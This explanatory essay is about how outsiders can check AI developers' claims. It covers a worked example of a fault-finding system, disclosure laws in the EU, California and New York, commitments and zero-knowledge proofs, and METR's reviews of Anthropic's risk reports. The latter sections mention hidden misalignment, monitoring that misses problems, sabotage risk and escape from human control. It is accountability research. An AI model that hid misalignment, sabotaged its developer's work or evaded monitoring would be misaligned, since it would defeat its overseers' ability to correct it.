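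"Alone" is misleading because only one report in twenty was right, so Meridian's output was of little use until the engineers had sorted it. The 2,000 runs cost $60,000, or about $1,500 for each real fault and $2,100 for each of the 29 new ones, not counting the engineers' pay. That might still be good value. A buyer would also want to know how many faults Meridian missed, which the company could estimate by planting faults in the programs and counting how many Meridian found.

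To support the claim about the planning module, the company would have to repeat the test without it, on the same programs and with the same budget. If Meridian found 38 faults without the module, the module probably contributed little, since two runs of the same system could easily differ by three. If it found five, either the module contributes a lot or Meridian came to rely on it in training and works badly without it. The company could find out which by testing a version trained from the start without the module.

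Even a large drop in both tests would not show that Meridian "understands a whole program at once". To test that claim, an investigator might compare faults that lie within one file with faults that arise from two distant files, then alter what the module passes to the rest of the system and see which faults Meridian stops finding. The company can publish the numbers for a capability claim in a paragraph, but for this experiment it would have to give someone access to the system.

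### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written disclosure rules for developers of the largest models. They were mainly trying to prevent serious harm, and only partly to help the public assess what companies say about their models.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. A provider must document its model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and computing use, among other things, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open models are exempt from this requirement. The provider must also publish a summary of its training content. If a model could pose risks on a very large scale, the provider must test for those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes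 that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose such risks. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that could pose these large-scale risks, but publish summaries only as far as the risks make this necessary.

The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI how many times Astra runs data through its layers. The public would not necessarily learn the answer.

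California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from using models inside the company. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

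New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to match California's SB 53 more closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that they copied the framework requirements from SB 53 and added a report for each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and types of output. Davis Polk adds that developers will also have to file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

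| Law | In force in December 2026? | What authorities receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Technical documentation on request, safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | A summary of training content, and some summaries of safety documents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Critical incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |
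| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Disclosure filings and safety incidents | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |

None of these laws would generally make Meridian's developer tell the public about the 779 false reports or the three engineers. If it lied about them to investors or customers, ordinary laws against fraud and false advertising would apply, as they did to the founder of Nate, but a company that doesn't mention the number of attempts usually breaks no law.

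### Reasons for keeping secrets

A company that has spent a year finding a better way to train models would give away much of its advantage by describing it. If AI is already advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, publishing ways to advance it faster could also harm everyone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that when Anthropic removed evidence from this outside assessment of its research, it said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The safety argument also serves a company's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular omission. Other details could help criminals, such as an unrepaired fault in a program or the kinds of request that a safety filter misses.

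These reasons are strong for some items in the table of claims and weak for others. A rival could learn a lot from Meridian's architecture or training data, but very little from the fact that 779 of its 820 reports were wrong. The amount of computing is somewhere in between, since it would help rivals estimate costs. An organiser can keep test questions secret to prevent contamination, then publish them when it retires the test. Nate's founder allegedly called the app's automation rate a trade secret. A company might reasonably protect the method behind such a figure, but investors can't judge a claim about automation without the figure.

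When secrecy is justified, a developer can still show the evidence to someone bound by a confidentiality agreement. It can also give evaluators supervised access to the model without letting them copy the weights. But the developer may then see their questions, and the evaluators can't be sure they are testing the model customers use. Cryptographers have developed two other methods that require less trust.

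### Sealing a plan in advance

A company can prove that it wrote a document before a certain date without letting anyone read it until later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It usually relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and no publicly known method can find two files that give the same string.

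Meridian's developer could use it as follows:

1. Before the test, staff write a file that lists the 500 programs, the number of runs, the exact version of the model and the rule for counting a fault. They add a long random number.
2. They compute the file's hash and publish it, or give it to a regulator, with the date.
3. They run the test.
4. They release the file. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the company has not changed the list or the rule since it saw the results.

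The random number keeps people from guessing the contents. Suppose a company sealed only the number of layers in its model and the number of passes through them. With up to 200 layers and ten passes, there are 2,000 combinations, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second to see which one matched. Adding a 256-bit random number to the file creates far too many combinations to try.

A company can also seal a long list and reveal its entries one at a time. It hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To reveal one entry out of 4,000, it releases the entry and 12 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. Anyone can then check the entry by recomputing the published hash, while the other 3,999 entries stay sealed. OpenAI could have done this with its list of mathematics problems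 before its model attempted them. An auditor could later have picked 50 entries at random and asked what had happened to each.

Sealing a plan takes little effort, since an ordinary computer can hash a file almost instantly. But a commitment proves only that the file existed when it was sealed and has not changed since. The company could have written something false in it. It could also seal ten plans and open only the one that worked out best, which would mislead people in the same way as filming sixty attempts and showing one. A public register of all sealed plans, with a deadline for opening each one, would prevent that for registered tests, but it would not reveal tests that the company ran without registering them.

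### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them why. For example, suppose a company claims it can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, and wants to keep its colouring secret.

1. The company swaps its three colours at random, for example turning every red region blue, every blue one green and every green one red. It then seals the colour of each region in a separate commitment.
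2. A checker picks any two neighbouring regions.
3. The company opens those two commitments and no others. The checker sees two different colours.
4. They start again, with a new random swap and new commitments.

Because of the swaps, the checker sees only two different colours picked at random each time, and can't work out the full colouring. But if the company has no valid colouring, at least one pair of neighbours must match in every round. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a 1% chance of choosing a matching pair. The probability that a cheating company passes all 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

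Mathematicians have proved that any statement with a proof a computer can check quickly can be turned into a map-colouring puzzle of this kind. One such statement is that a particular set of secret weights, given a particular question, produces a particular answer. Practical systems use faster methods than map colouring, but the procedure is similar. A developer publishes a commitment to its weights, an evaluator supplies the questions, and the developer returns each answer with a proof that it came from those weights. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer could not secretly use a stronger model for the test or let an employee correct the answers.

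The developer needs much more computing to produce such a proof than to run the model. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reported that they could prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Without a proof, suitable hardware could run that pass in about a second. Proofs probably take less computing now, but leading models are far larger, and an agent may make thousands of passes during one task.

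Such a proof would still be valid if an employee had written the decisive hint into the prompt, because the weights did produce the answer from that prompt. It would not show whether the test was any good. It also would not show whether the model had seen the questions in training unless the developer proved facts about the training too, which would take vastly more computing. The common methods hide the weights but reveal the architecture, so they would not help a developer who wants to keep a loop in its network secret. The proof is evidence about the model's behaviour, so someone who wanted to know what the weights were doing would still have to run experiments on them.

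Neither method could have settled a question such as whether a company's safety monitoring works well, because answering it requires somebody to read and judge many examples.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had in mid-July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument for this estimate into claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

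METR, the organisation that tested whether models reveal their use of clues, read an internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

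The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered this by reading more carefully.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it. It also left some embarrassing information in the public version. The title of The Next Web's article indicates that the company disclosed running 133 million chats with contractors without its filters against biological weapons. But a company can have a good reason for each omission and still give the public too favourable a picture.

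Something similar happened with the report's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that the research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said a factor above two seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate, but many readers would have taken it to mean well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the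 July models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

### What a reader can conclude from a reviewer's summary

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems, so they could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but not whether Anthropic had left something out. They agreed that risk was low, but their agreement depends on what the July models could not do, so it gives little reassurance about more capable models. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accurately summarizes the review as METR questioning the method while affirming that risk is low, but a reader who remembered only the heading would not know when to stop relying on that low-risk judgment.

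METR had much more access for its assessment of Anthropic's research in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

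Readers can see some of the evidence for this. On Anthropic's version of a public index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to say so, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the public figures are not the main basis for the conclusion, and roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

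METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Confidential review is weakest for evidence of this kind. A competent and honest reviewer can look up whether staff corrected a model's answers, or whether it made 40 attempts or 4,000, and a second reviewer would find the same thing. But when experts could reasonably interpret the evidence differently, a summary gives readers one group's interpretation and no way to compare it with others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. In a field this young, Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because researchers can't develop good standards from judgements they can't examine.

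That argument is convincing for evidence about risk, much of which would reveal little about how to build a better model. It applies less easily to the redacted evidence about research speed, because a description of what made Anthropic faster might help its competitors speed up too. Anthropic could seal that evidence with a commitment now and publish it once competitors had little to gain from it. The commitment would show that the evidence had not changed in the meantime.

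### Veto, payment and access

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while it was reviewing the text.

When a company can veto the publication of reviews, a published endorsement is weaker evidence if the company commissioned several reviews. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An endorsement is then 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true. If the company hires one reviewer and would always publish an endorsement, a veto doesn't change that ratio, though it does mean that a missing review might be a bad one. But if the company hires five independent reviewers and publishes only the best review, it will have an endorsement for 67% of false claims and practically all true ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. A veto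 also does harm if reviewers soften their conclusions to avoid it, which readers can't see. Readers therefore need to know how many reviews the company commissioned, and whether the reviewer could have announced that the company had blocked one.

The terms have since changed. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analyses. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's November publications, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Such disclosure is very useful to readers and places little burden on the company.

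METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Refusing payment removes one obvious incentive to please the company, but METR still has an incentive to keep its access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

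METR's published reviews are some evidence that these ties have not made it uncritical. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and assessed the removals against four criteria. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public report. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written that, or the October review. But readers can't compare these reviews with what a reviewer with no ties and guaranteed access would have written. Gyges's point about authority would also still apply if METR were fully independent.

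Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor over a critical report, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The European Commission has powers closer to a bank supervisor's. Under the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and require the provider to give them access, including to source code. It can do so only to investigate very large-scale risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, and not simply because a company has made an impressive claim.
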